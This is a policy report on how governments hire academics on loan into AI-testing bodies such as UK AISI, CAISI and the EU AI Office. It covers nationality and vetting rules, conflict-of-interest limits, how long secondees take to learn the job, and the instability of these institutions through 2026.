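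UK AISI has dealt with this by building its own recruitment team. The institute's job advertisement *Deputy Director Talent Operations* describes a specialist group that seeks out researchers and engineers who would not normally consider government. For non-technical posts, the institute follows civil service interview rules but does not require the rigid answer format that many departments use. Smaller bodies could get some of the same benefit by inviting outside academics to help assess candidates. However, the field is so small that the assessors would often know the applicants, so the agency would need to check both for conflicts of interest.

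### Nationality

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor their visas. Its other staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. In the United States, federal rules reserve most career civil service posts for citizens and nationals. EU staff rules normally require the EU AI Office to hire only citizens of EU member states, though the Commission can make exceptions.

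The table applies these rules to three academics, none of whom has a second citizenship or settled status in Britain.

| Academic | UK AISI, technical | UK AISI, policy or legal | US career post | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American professor at Stanford | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Indian citizen finishing a doctorate at MIT | Yes | Yes, with a right to work | No | No |
| German lecturer in Munich | Yes | No | No | Yes |

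The British rules restrict scholars of regulation much more than engineers. An American engineer could join UK AISI's technical staff, but an American expert on AI law could not take a legal post there. Since the technical team can include people of any nationality, nationality in itself does not seem to be the security risk. A stronger reason for the restriction is that policy staff advise ministers on national interests, but that applies less to someone who only analyses foreign regulation.

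The American rules exclude the most AI researchers. International students earned about 64% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2019, according to Stanford's 2021 AI Index. If the share is still similar, a US agency that can appoint only citizens cannot hire nearly two-thirds of new AI PhDs, regardless of pay or their interest in the job. Some become citizens later, but usually after many years. The problem is probably smaller in law and political science, where a larger share of doctoral students in the US are citizens.

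Some organisations that lend staff to government have more eligible people than others. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that researchers at small safety non-profits are more likely to be citizens than those at large technology companies, partly because small organisations find it harder to sponsor visas. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE also employ many citizens who already have security clearances. An agency in a hurry may therefore borrow from them rather than from a university, even if the university has the better expert.

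### Security vetting

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. Only some jobs at an AI institute need one. For example, staff who test whether a model could help build a weapon may have to compare its answers with classified material.

In Britain, the main obstacle for foreign academics is the residence requirement for security clearance. UK AISI says the two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Check, usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires at least ten. A Canadian who has just finished a four-year doctorate at Oxford would normally meet the requirement for the lower levels, but one arriving from Toronto would not. UK AISI could still hire the newcomer for a technical job that needs no clearance.

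In the United States, only citizens can get a security clearance, though non-citizens can sometimes get limited access to particular information. A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators interview the candidate's relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours, and the check costs the agency more than $5,000.

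These waits can use up most of a short leave. A professor on a one-year leave who starts work at once but waits nine months for a Top Secret clearance has only three months left for the classified work. The agency could avoid this by starting the check before the leave begins, but it would have to choose the person and pay for the check well in advance. The Institute for Law & AI likewise wants agencies to clear outside experts before an emergency in which they are needed.

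Some agencies grant interim clearances after a first review of the paperwork, which can save several months. Others restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. Agencies also apply the rules on past drug use differently. Some accept almost none, while others overlook use from several years ago, and this uncertainty may deter academics from applying. The vetting guidelines also cover foreign contacts, and academics may have more of these to explain than most applicants because they write papers with colleagues abroad and supervise students from many countries.

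### Which interests cause a conflict

A candidate who passes vetting may still be barred from part of the job. Federal law forbids officials to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. For an academic on detail, that employer is still the university. In *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, set out what this means for academics.

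The simplest conflict arises when a professor owns a substantial stake in an AI company whose model they would be testing. The professor can stay out of the work, ask for a waiver or sell the shares. People on loan don't usually sell, partly because of tax. Federal employees who sell to avoid a conflict can apply to defer the tax on their gains, but an academic on detail cannot. For a one-year loan, staying out of the work is usually easier, but it is a serious loss to a small team if its best evaluator cannot work on the models of one leading company.

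Consultancy and company grants are harder to judge. Someone who is still paid to advise an AI company has an obvious interest in its success. A company grant to a professor's laboratory pays for students and equipment, so the professor may not gain personally, but the university could lose the grant over a bad test result. An ethics officer has to decide whether the effect on the university's finances is direct and predictable or only possible.

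The university's interests also limit what the academic can do. Without a waiver, a professor supervising a government research project cannot recommend their own university for further work. Some agencies issue waivers so that borrowed staff can manage grants involving their universities, if the grants are unrelated to their own research. Others refuse, because the academic's main loyalty may still be to the university.

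An academic on full leave from a university may work on general policies that affect all universities in much the same way, such as a common standard for reporting AI tests. This exemption from the conflict-of-interest rules does not cover someone who still works for the university part-time. Part-time loans are cheaper and disrupt teaching less, but the conflict rules for them are stricter in this respect.

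Academics on loan to the federal government may not represent anyone else before it. A professor can remain the lead researcher on a federal grant and write the next application, but a colleague outside government has to sign and submit it. These limits are looser for people on loan for 130 days or fewer in a year. Academics on loan also cannot accept outside payment for publishing something they wrote as part of their government duties, which could affect a professor who hopes to turn the work into a paid book.

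How much academics must disclose depends on the post. Those who take an established senior position for more than 60 days in a year may have to publish details of their finances. Those given temporary duties instead usually avoid this but may have to file a confidential report. Their university may also require disclosure. MIT's *Key Policy Guidelines* require staff to keep their declarations of outside professional work up to date during leaves and sabbaticals.

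Ethics checks work badly when an agency tries to save time. The American Bar Association notes that borrowed staff often arrive before their assignment officially begins, and before anyone has defined their role or given them ethics training. An ethics officer cannot tell, for example, whether a person's grant from Google creates a conflict without knowing whether that person will test Google's models.

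In Britain, the department that hires someone by exception is responsible for checking their background and interests. Some departments make recruits declare conflicts to a director and agree on how to manage them. This leaves room for judgement, but two departments could treat the same grant from a company differently.

### Limits after government service

Academics on loan also face limits when they return to their universities. Under US law, they can never represent another party to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or grant, in which they played a substantial part as officials. A professor who helped assess applications for a grant, for example, could not later negotiate that grant's terms for a university. If a matter was under their official responsibility in their last year in government but they played no substantial part in it, the ban lasts two years.

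These bans do not affect most academic work. A returning professor can teach, criticise government policy and do new research on AI testing, but cannot disclose confidential information. The Partnership for Public Service makes the limits sound broader in a summary for candidates, where it says they restrict advising others as well as representing them. According to Cusick, the ban on advising covers only certain trade and treaty negotiations and lasts one year. A professor who relied on the summary might needlessly refuse to help colleagues. The Energy Department has lost candidates over post-service limits, so agencies have good reason to explain them precisely.

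Highly paid people also face a one-year ban on representing others before their former agency. It can apply to borrowed academics whose total pay is at least 86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule, or about $197,000 in 2026. The ban would apply to the professor in the earlier budget example if the agency reimbursed the full-year salary of $200,000. If the university paid 10%, the agency would reimburse $180,000, and the ban would apply only if the government post itself normally paid at the senior rate. Compensation for lost consulting fees can also push someone over the threshold.

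The law exempts university employees from the one-year ban when they contact the agency on the university's behalf, so the ban matters more to professors who also consult for companies and to think tank researchers.

Looking for a new job can create a conflict of interest before an official leaves the current one. According to the State Department's *Seeking Employment and Post-Government Restrictions* (2024), officials seeking work with an outside employer cannot work on matters that affect that employer. A postdoc at CAISI who applied to an AI company would have to stop testing its models. Applying to universities would restrict the postdoc's work less, unless that work affected the universities' funding.

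Britain reviews the outside jobs that departing officials want to take. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has handled the most senior cases, while departments decide others. The Commission considered 20 cases in its first seven weeks in this role (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*). The Ministry of Defence imposed a typical condition when it told a general joining a services company not to use information from his time in government to benefit his new employer (*MOD business appointment rules*, 2026). For an academic returning from UK AISI, a similar condition would matter most in paid consultancy for an AI company.

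### What governments would lose by loosening the rules

Conflict-of-interest rules protect governments' access to AI models and the credibility of their tests, as well as public money. AI companies would have reason to withhold unreleased models if a government tester were also advising a competitor. A lenient result would have little credibility if the tester owned shares in the company. Post-employment rules restrict what officials can do for a future employer, because an official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it.

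The Institute for Law & AI suggests easing some of these limits in emergencies. It argues that someone who serves for only a few weeks has less opportunity to act on a conflict. But the agency also has less time to discover one, and in those weeks the expert might decide whether a company has to withdraw its product. The institute's other suggestion, to keep such people away from particular information and decisions, is safer. A professor with a grant from one company could test other companies' models, provided someone else on the team could test the funder's.

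The rules that slow hiring or restrict it by nationality are easier to relax than those on conflicts of interest. Agencies could have their legal, finance and ethics offices review an academic's loan to government at the same time without removing any safeguard. Opening technical posts to non-citizens would involve some risk, but UK AISI already does so and limits security clearances separately. Most of the delay in hiring academics comes from paperwork and from investigations that agencies could start earlier, so governments could hire much faster without weakening the conflict-of-interest rules.

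## What an outsider has to learn about a government body

An academic who has passed vetting and started work may know more about AI than anyone else in the office without knowing who makes decisions or when. This organisation-specific knowledge covers a body's powers, procedures, people and timetable. People learn most of it inside the body and can make little use of it elsewhere, whereas subject expertise, such as skill in testing models or a grasp of liability law, is useful to many employers.

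Economists similarly distinguish general skills, which make a worker more productive at many firms, from firm-specific skills, which do so at only one. Gary Becker, who developed the idea in the 1960s, used it to explain who pays for training. Workers will pay to learn general skills because they can take them to a better job. They have much less reason to pay for firm-specific skills, and an employer will pay for those only if it expects workers to stay long enough to repay the cost.

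By this reasoning, an agency benefits little from the time its staff spend teaching academics on loan, because the academics will leave in a year or two. They also have little reason to learn procedures they will soon stop using, and their universities benefit even less from that training.

Some knowledge lies between the two kinds. Someone who has learned at UK AISI how companies give testers access to unreleased models could use much of that knowledge at the EU AI Office, but knowing how British ministers like to receive advice would not help there.

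### What an AI-governance academic usually lacks

A scholar of regulation may arrive with proposals that the body has no legal power to carry out. The EU AI Office can fine companies, but the US institute made no rules when Reich worked there. Its job was to inform the policymakers who might make them. Congress had never authorised or funded it, and companies took part voluntarily. A plan that relied on forcing a company to hand over its model would have been useless there, even if well argued.

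The institute's agreement with each company also set the terms on which testers could use that company's models, and a newcomer needs to know those terms before designing a test. It also helps to know why the company agreed. Reich thinks the companies gained from outside testing because they could say they were not grading their own work and might limit their liability if something went wrong. But he had no direct knowledge of the White House's original talks with the companies, even though he was one of the first staff members.

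Newcomers also have to learn what they cannot say. The American tests covered a few dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and did not show whether a model was safe in ordinary use. Reich worried that people would treat the tests as a seal of approval, and staff kept repeating "we are not a safety certification agency". An academic who told a journalist that a model had "passed" would have undermined that message.

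Outsiders can find it just as hard to learn who makes decisions. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton (2024), in *Stepping Out*, studied academics on loan to British government departments, who often could not get a clear answer about who their internal client was, or which team should approach which, and in what order. Some went outside the usual channels to move a project along, which caused friction.

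British departments also separate policy officials, who design proposals for ministers, from analysts, who supply the evidence and usually work in another directorate. *Stepping Up* (Morris and Tofts, 2025) reports that in the next round of the same scheme, most academics in central departments worked with the analysts. An academic who expected to draft policy could therefore be placed with analysts instead of the officials who draft it.

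Officials may not want to settle a question. When the Americans were considering whether to open their international network of institutes to China, they could also leave the matter deliberately vague and decide later. A political theorist would want to argue for the best design, but an official first has to know whether the government wants to choose one yet.

Advice also has to be in a form officials can use. One host told Morris and Tofts that academics' reports were extremely long and technical, even for government analysts. The Ministry of Justice found that academics were sometimes surprised to learn that research done inside the department goes through the same approval process as outside research.

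Academics can learn some of this in advance, since the ministry's process follows published government guides to analysis and evaluation. Other rules are unwritten, and Evidence & Policy's *Beyond barriers* (2025) calls the effort of understanding them "decoding work". Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, says that the residence rules for security clearance can stop experts from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Those experts presumably also can't learn from what officials say there.

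An outsider may have fewer habits to learn at a new institute. When Irving was deciding whether to join UK AISI, he asked what he would do there if other people already ran the tests. Someone replied, "What do you think?" and he filled a whiteboard with topics. A month after starting, he went to the Seoul AI summit with the British delegation. He spent most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

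His experience suggests that a senior scientist can be useful almost immediately in a young organisation, especially alongside colleagues who know law, policy and diplomacy. A legal scholar at the EU AI Office would probably need longer. Although the Office is new, it is part of the European Commission, and much of a lawyer's work there has to follow procedures the Commission has built up over decades.

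### How long British academics took to settle in

The best evidence on how long this learning takes comes from British government departments in general, not from AI institutes. In 2021 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public funder of social science, began a pilot policy fellowship scheme. It spent £2.5 million placing 24 researchers from 20 universities in ten government host organisations, according to *Building bridges between research and policy* (Benson-Egglenton and Flinders, 2025).

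Each fellowship lasted up to 18 months. It began with up to three months of preparation, at about one day a week. The fellow then spent six to 12 months with the department, at least three days a week, followed by up to three months sharing the lessons.

Flinders and Benson-Egglenton evaluated the pilot for the funder. Nobody had dropped out of the scheme. In February and March 2024 they interviewed 18 of the 24 fellows and 11 host staff. All 18 fellows had enjoyed the experience and felt they had learned a great deal about how research reaches policy.

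Some fellows found the learning curve steep, and a few never fully understood how their department worked. One department recruited a fellow for their data science skills, but the fellow spent the first few months meeting people and did almost no data science. The meetings helped the fellow's career but delayed the department's work.

Staff turnover made learning harder, because much of what a newcomer learns is who does what. In one case, the official who wrote the project description left before the fellow arrived. The fellow's first manager then went on long-term leave, and the next one did not understand why the fellow was there. The host admitted that the department had not made the most of the placement.

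The evaluators had no comparison group, so they could not tell from the interviews how much more the fellows achieved than other analysts would have. The interviews may also understate the damage from turnover, because the evaluators did not interview ten people who were on long-term leave or had changed jobs, and those people may have known most about the placements that went wrong.

The second round, in 2023, was larger, with 47 fellows and 26 hosts. The organisers doubled preparation time to two days a week. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the fellows had to extend their secondments because they had started late. A general election in 2024 also changed ministers and priorities partway through.

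Morris and Tofts held focus groups with 32 of these fellows and 21 hosts. Many fellows and several hosts thought 12 months in the department was too short, and the evaluators recommended extending the whole fellowship from 18 months to two years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who enjoy a placement tend to want more of it, and hosts were getting an extra member of staff largely paid for by someone else. The evaluators were also close to such schemes, as one coordinates policy fellowships at University College London and the other was on secondment there from the Welsh Government. Still, both fellows and hosts made the complaint, and it fits the earlier accounts of slow starts.

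### Twelve months compared with two years

To see how learning time affects the value of a placement, suppose an academic needs four months of full-time work to learn how a government body operates, and gets half as much done in those months as later. The academic spends the last month handing over files and contacts and does no new work. These figures are assumptions, chosen to fit fellows' accounts of losing "a few months" at the start.

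Every figure in the table is in months of full-time work, on the assumption that someone working three days a week needs the same number of working days to learn the job as someone working five.

| Placement | Total time | Learning | Handover | Fully effective | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, full-time | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 24 months, full-time | 24 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 21 |
| 12 months, three days a week | 7.2 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
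| 24 months, three days a week | 14.4 | 4 | 1 | 9.4 | 11.4 |

A full-time academic who stays for two years does 21 months of useful work, nine in the first year and 12 in the second. Two who each stay for one year do 18 months between them. The three-month difference is modest, and an agency might reasonably give it up to get two kinds of expertise, or because universities are more willing to release people for one year than for two.

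The problem is worse for part-time placements. An academic who works three days a week for a year is fully effective for only 2.2 months' worth of work. Staying for a second year raises the total useful work from 4.2 months to 11.4, or 2.7 times as much. The example may slightly underestimate part-timers, because some learning comes from watching a decision develop over several months, which takes them no longer than it takes full-time staff.

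The result also depends on how long the body takes to learn. If a full-time academic needed only two months, one two-year placement would produce 22 months of useful work, and two one-year placements would produce 20. If learning took six months, the figures would be 18 and 12.

A longer placement is more likely to include a reorganisation, which can make some of what the academic has learned out of date. If a reorganisation forced the academic to spend another two months learning at half speed, the two-year total would fall from 21 months to 20. That is still more than two people would achieve between them in one-year placements, even without a reorganisation.

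The calculation leaves out the host's time. Officials have to explain the same things to each new arrival, so two short placements take twice as much teaching as one long one. The calculation also treats all work as equally valuable, but the most sensitive tasks, such as negotiating access to a new model, tend to go to people whom colleagues already trust. An academic who stays only a year may leave just as those tasks become available to them.

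### Why secondments fail

McAlary and colleagues studied the problem for the Institute for Government, drawing on interviews with more than 30 officials, academics and people who bring the two together. Besides the missing work plans and busy managers already described, they heard about three causes of failure:

- Staff turnover leaves the academic in a team that keeps changing.
- Academics get no proper induction into the civil service, and officials get no training in how to manage an academic.
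- The academic and the department expect different things from the placement.

In the first ESRC scheme, a fellow and their line manager had different expectations of the job. The fellow saw it as building links between officials and researchers, and many colleagues valued the result. The line manager had expected a report on a topic and, in the fellow's view, was disappointed. Both expectations fit the scheme's stated aims, which included research advice and wider links between government and universities.

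These failures are more common in one-off secondments, according to McAlary and colleagues, because nobody has the job of supporting the academic. Some one-off secondments also have a more burdensome recruitment process than permanent schemes. AI institutes are likely to use one-off secondments because they often need a particular specialist at short notice. The evidence comes from interviews, and nobody counted how many secondments of each type had failed.

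The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement project, which ran from 2020 to 2024, drew six points of guidance from its own placements. *Research to Policy Fellowships* (Tofts and Parker, 2024) lists them as preparation, embedding, experimentation, flexibility, mutual understanding and integration.

The host should define the academic's role before they arrive and then make them part of a team. The two sides should design the work together, leave room for the academic to challenge it, and adjust the project if priorities change. They should also learn how each other works and share the results with colleagues in both government and the university. Most of these steps are meant to reduce the time a newcomer spends working out what someone in the government body already knows.

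Britain's science department has put much of it into practice. Since April 2023 a dedicated team, the Expert Exchange Programme, has managed secondments there. Its 12-month part-time fellowship begins with induction training and brings the fellows together every quarter. Each placement starts from a written problem, and the fellow and the officials develop the project together. The team finds candidates through expert bodies, including learned societies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. It also helps other parts of the department arrange secondments, including an open-source AI fellowship with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

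A permanent team can keep the knowledge that would otherwise leave with each manager. McAlary and colleagues recommend that other departments copy the model, but they give no figures showing that its fellows achieve more. If the fellows work three days a week or less, they have little time at full effectiveness in a year, as in the example above, so the induction has to be very good.

Flinders and Benson-Egglenton recommend giving each fellow two contacts in the department, so that the fellow still has one if the other leaves. A government email address was also surprisingly useful, because people who might have ignored a message from a university replied to it.

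Governments can also teach AI to officials who already know how government works. Wallich and a colleague at UK AISI developed training that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider. Such a course can help officials ask sensible questions about a model's abilities, but it cannot prepare them to design the tests, so it does more to help them work with academics than to replace academics.

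### What the knowledge is worth after the academic returns

An academic who returns to a university quickly loses access to the government body. Several British fellows described a "cliff-edge" when their accounts closed overnight, in some cases before they had finished their work. One fellow from the 2023 group complained that they could no longer use the staff directory to find out who worked on a topic. Another, from the 2021 group, stayed in touch for about six months, but by then almost all their former colleagues had moved and the organisation had restructured.

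Some of what the fellows learned lasted longer. They came back better at writing short, clear advice and at judging when officials can use new evidence. These skills are useful with many departments, so they are more general than organisation-specific. Seven of the 2021 fellows reported joining government advisory groups as part of the fellowship, although Morris and Tofts could not tell whether those roles had continued.

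The best evidence that inside knowledge can keep its value comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Middleton's *Stepping into NSF*, in the magazine Physics Today, reports that the agency's rotators go home with a deep understanding of how it works. One of the programme's stated aims is for rotators to pass that knowledge on to their home universities (NSF, 2022).

Hoenen's *The value of insiders* tests whether colleagues benefit from a rotator's return by comparing newly appointed assistant professors in departments to which a rotator had recently returned with similar scientists in control groups. Those with a returning rotator raised almost $200,000 more from the foundation, which doubled their research resources. Hoenen attributes the gain to knowledge the rotator passes on. For example, a former rotator can explain how the foundation reviews proposals and help a junior colleague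 frame one.

Comparing the professors with control groups makes this result much stronger evidence than the British interviews. Some doubt remains because departments that send people to the foundation may already be improving in ways that the controls miss. A department's gain is also not a gain to science as a whole, because the foundation's budget is limited and most of the money one department wins would otherwise have gone to another.

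A university deciding whether to release a professor, though, cares about the gain to its own department. The knowledge stays useful because the university keeps dealing with the same agency. An academic returning from UK AISI could also help colleagues understand what the institute wants from outside research, but its grants are far smaller than the foundation's.

Governments could keep more of the benefit of a fellowship by staying in touch with former fellows. The British Foreign Office brings its current academic fellows together with about 20 former ones every six months. Morris and Tofts want a similar network for all the fellowships, with a closed LinkedIn group so that members can find one another after they change jobs. In an emergency, an AI institute could also bring back a former secondee who knows its procedures faster than it could bring in a stranger, provided the procedures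 hadn't changed and the secondee's clearance was still valid.

Benson-Egglenton and Flinders conclude that individual fellows made valuable contributions, but that lasting change in how government uses evidence is harder to achieve. One 2021 fellow's final report did help make the case for a new post. But when the officials who worked with a fellow move on, their successors may have to learn the same lessons again.

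### The case for remaining an outsider

Some people would question whether academics should learn a department's ways. An outsider may ask why officials run a test in a certain way, or spot an assumption that they no longer notice. On this view, an expert who spent two years learning the procedures would slowly lose that independence and come to think as the officials do.

Hosts in both British evaluations gave this argument some support. They valued fellows who challenged the team's thinking, and one said a fellow had made colleagues look at their evidence "in the cold light of reality". Another thought staff could speak more frankly to an independent academic than to a colleague. An official told one fellow that most of the analytical teams they had worked with now "asked better questions".

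But these fellows knew something about their departments, because they had government email accounts, saw internal data and went to meetings. One host concluded that a contractor would have had worse access to data than the fellow and would have missed the policy discussions the fellow joined. Another host found that academics outside the team understood its aims less well. Not everyone agreed, and at least one team chose to consider consultants after practical problems with its fellowship.

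Outsiders can also have too much influence. One fellow noticed that experienced officials deferred to an academic title even on subjects the officials knew better. In an AI institute, a famous professor's mistaken idea about what a company will agree to could waste months if nobody felt able to correct it.

The argument conflates unfamiliarity with independence, which need not go together. One fellow felt freer to challenge colleagues because there was no need to build a long career in the department. A professor with a university post to return to keeps that freedom throughout their time in government, and by the end also knows where a challenge can still change a decision. A postdoc whose contract is about to end may be less free, particularly if the department is their best hope of a next job.

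An outsider's unfamiliarity with a government body fades with time. It is most useful for tasks such as reviewing whether an institute's tests measure what they are meant to measure, and a visit of a few weeks may be enough for that. Someone drafting guidance under the EU's AI Act or agreeing terms of access with a company needs to know the body's powers and people, so an extra year there helps much more than unfamiliarity does.

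## Whether the post will last

An extra year in government makes an academic more useful only if the post still exists. Academics make most of the sacrifices early, when they relocate, hand over students and put research aside. The benefit comes later and depends on whether the government body survives, keeps a mission the academic cares about and has leaders who use the work.

Suppose each of those three has an 80% chance of lasting two years. If they are independent, the chance that all three last is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. A new government tends to change all three at once, so the true figure is probably higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

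In the earlier example, a full-time academic does 21 months of useful work in a two-year placement and nine in a one-year placement. If the two-year post has a one-in-three chance of ending after a year, the expected total falls from 21 months to 17, though the academic still has to do just as much to move and learn the job.

If the post disappears, a professor on leave can return to a paid job, but a postdoc has no job to return to. A postdoc whose employer closed in January would already have missed most of that year's academic hiring.

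### An institute without its own law

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of voluntary promises that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 to let the government test their models before release. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute that November at the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House in February 2024.

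A US agency normally has an authorising law, which creates it and sets its tasks, and an appropriation, which funds it, usually for one year. The institute had no authorising law, so a new commerce secretary could rename or redirect it without asking Congress. Reich recalls that it ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, although FedScoop puts its funding at $10 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025.

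### Dismissals feared in early 2025

On the first day of the Trump administration in January 2025, the Office of Personnel Management suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are much easier to dismiss than other staff. *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains that probation covers newly hired career officials, people who have moved between agencies and some newly promoted managers. Virtually everyone at the institute was on probation because it was so new, so a mass dismissal would have nearly emptied it.

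That had not happened by early March. The personnel office had added a paragraph to its memo to clarify that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone. Reich, who had left by then, believed most of the staff hired under Biden were still in their jobs. Kelly and a few others had left, but by choice. Neither account covers later cuts at NIST, the institute's parent body.

The threat could still have deterred recruits. An academic considering an offer that February would have known about the memo but not its outcome. Someone on loan, as Reich had been, is not on probation, but the agency can end the loan at any time.

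### Two new names

The institute had been "bracing for changes" since the inauguration, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which drops the word "safety".

Lutnick complained that the government had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* still listed voluntary agreements with companies and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the centre's tasks. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as a continuation of the core mission.

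The international work changed more, because CAISI was now supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Someone testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon might have noticed little difference, but a scholar who had joined to build cooperation between governments would have had a quite different job.

The next name change was mostly cosmetic. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

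### Directors and publications in 2026

Changes of leadership have been more disruptive than changes of name. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. It replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which it was in a dispute with.

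When Fall resigned in July, the administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

The mass dismissals of 2025 remained a fear, but Burns lost a job. His case is a warning to academics with company links, because an ethics officer can tell a candidate whether a past grant or job breaks the rules but can't predict whether the company will later fall out with the government.

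CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The halt in publishing may matter more than who the director is to an assistant professor who needs publications to win tenure.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House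 office. The article, carried by ABC News, also says the centre had lost staff but doesn't say how many.

### Bills to give CAISI a legal basis

Members of Congress have been trying to pass an authorising law since 2024. The House Science Committee approved one bill that September, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). A Senate committee approved another the same year, and four senators from both parties revived it in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

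The latest House bill passed the House Science Committee by 29 votes to none in June 2026. The draft text of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would:

- establish the centre within NIST for five years
- authorise $20 million a year, twice its present budget
- let it pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice-president's salary, well above the current federal ceiling
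- require yearly reports on gaps in its staff, with advice on using fellowships and temporary assignments to fill them.

Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, considers $20 million too little. He proposed $100 million a year and no limit on the number of experts, then withdrew both amendments until the right figures were clearer, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

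*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill had not reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass a wider AI package, with $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If they fail, the bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again.

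The centre may still get its law. Democrats, who backed the bill in committee, will control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The two parties disagree more about whether federal rules should override state AI laws than about the bill.

An authorising law would make the centre much harder to abolish. It would not guarantee funding, which Congress would still vote on separately, and the administration would still choose the director. Five years is long enough to cover even a four-year loan of an academic from a university.

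### The National Science Foundation's cut in rotators

Visiting academics can have little protection even at an agency established by law. Congress created the NSF in 1950, and the agency had borrowed researchers for decades. On 9 May 2025 it announced that it would cut its temporary workforce from 368 people to about 70, a fall of 81%, according to NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025). The 368 included academics on loan, visiting scientists on the federal payroll and other temporary staff.

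The agency planned to make the cut mainly by letting appointments expire. It would keep about 70 posts for key leaders and work on the president's priorities: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and turning research into practical uses. It did not say how many of the 70 would be for AI.

Zhang (2026) reports in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* that the agency's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, later explained that managers had looked for skills that supported those priorities and had not renewed people who were "not a good match". Under that test, a machine-learning researcher had a better chance of staying than most scientists, but a scholar of AI regulation might not have, since the administration wanted less regulation.

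Rotators also lost authority. In October 2024 they held six of the agency's eight assistant director posts and half of its 36 division director posts. By May 2026 career officials led all seven directorates whose top post was filled. This change had a legal reason that predates the Trump administration. Federal guidance from 2022 bars people who are not federal employees from supervising those who are, and the agency's inspector general had told it to comply.

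By February 2026 the NSF wanted to hire again. It had lost 18.3% of its workforce in about a year, and Cheatham called the remaining headcount of about 1,300 "too low", according to Eos (2026). He did not say how many of the new staff would be rotators. In April the White House fired the agency's entire governing board.

### What the cut means for universities

A university that lends a professor has to plan for the professor's return, so an appointment that ends on the agreed date causes little trouble. Most of the NSF's cuts ended appointments on schedule, but they hurt universities and rotators who had counted on an extension.

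A loan that ends early costs the university more. In the earlier budget example, a professor normally costs the university $195,000 a year and a full-time replacement costs $104,000. If the agency pays the professor's whole package for two years, the university saves $182,000. If the agency instead ends the loan after one year and the replacement has a two-year contract, the university saves $91,000 in the first year and spends an extra $104,000 in the second. It loses $13,000 overall, although it has an additional teacher for the second year.

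Universities can limit this risk by hiring replacements one year at a time, but short contracts attract fewer good candidates. An agency could instead promise to pay for the replacement until the contract ends if it cancels the loan. CAISI would have more need than other agencies to make this promise because its leadership is unsettled, but its small budget would also make the promise harder to keep.

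The NSF's decision may also make deans more cautious about other agencies. If a programme that brought universities clear benefits could shrink by four-fifths, deans have little reason to assume a newer one is safe. The cut could also help AI bodies, because some academics who would once have gone to the NSF may now be available. Nobody has yet measured either effect.

### Britain and the European Union

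| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No authorising law | Part of a department, set up without an act of Parliament | Duties under the AI Act |
| Funding | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | Part of the Commission's budget |
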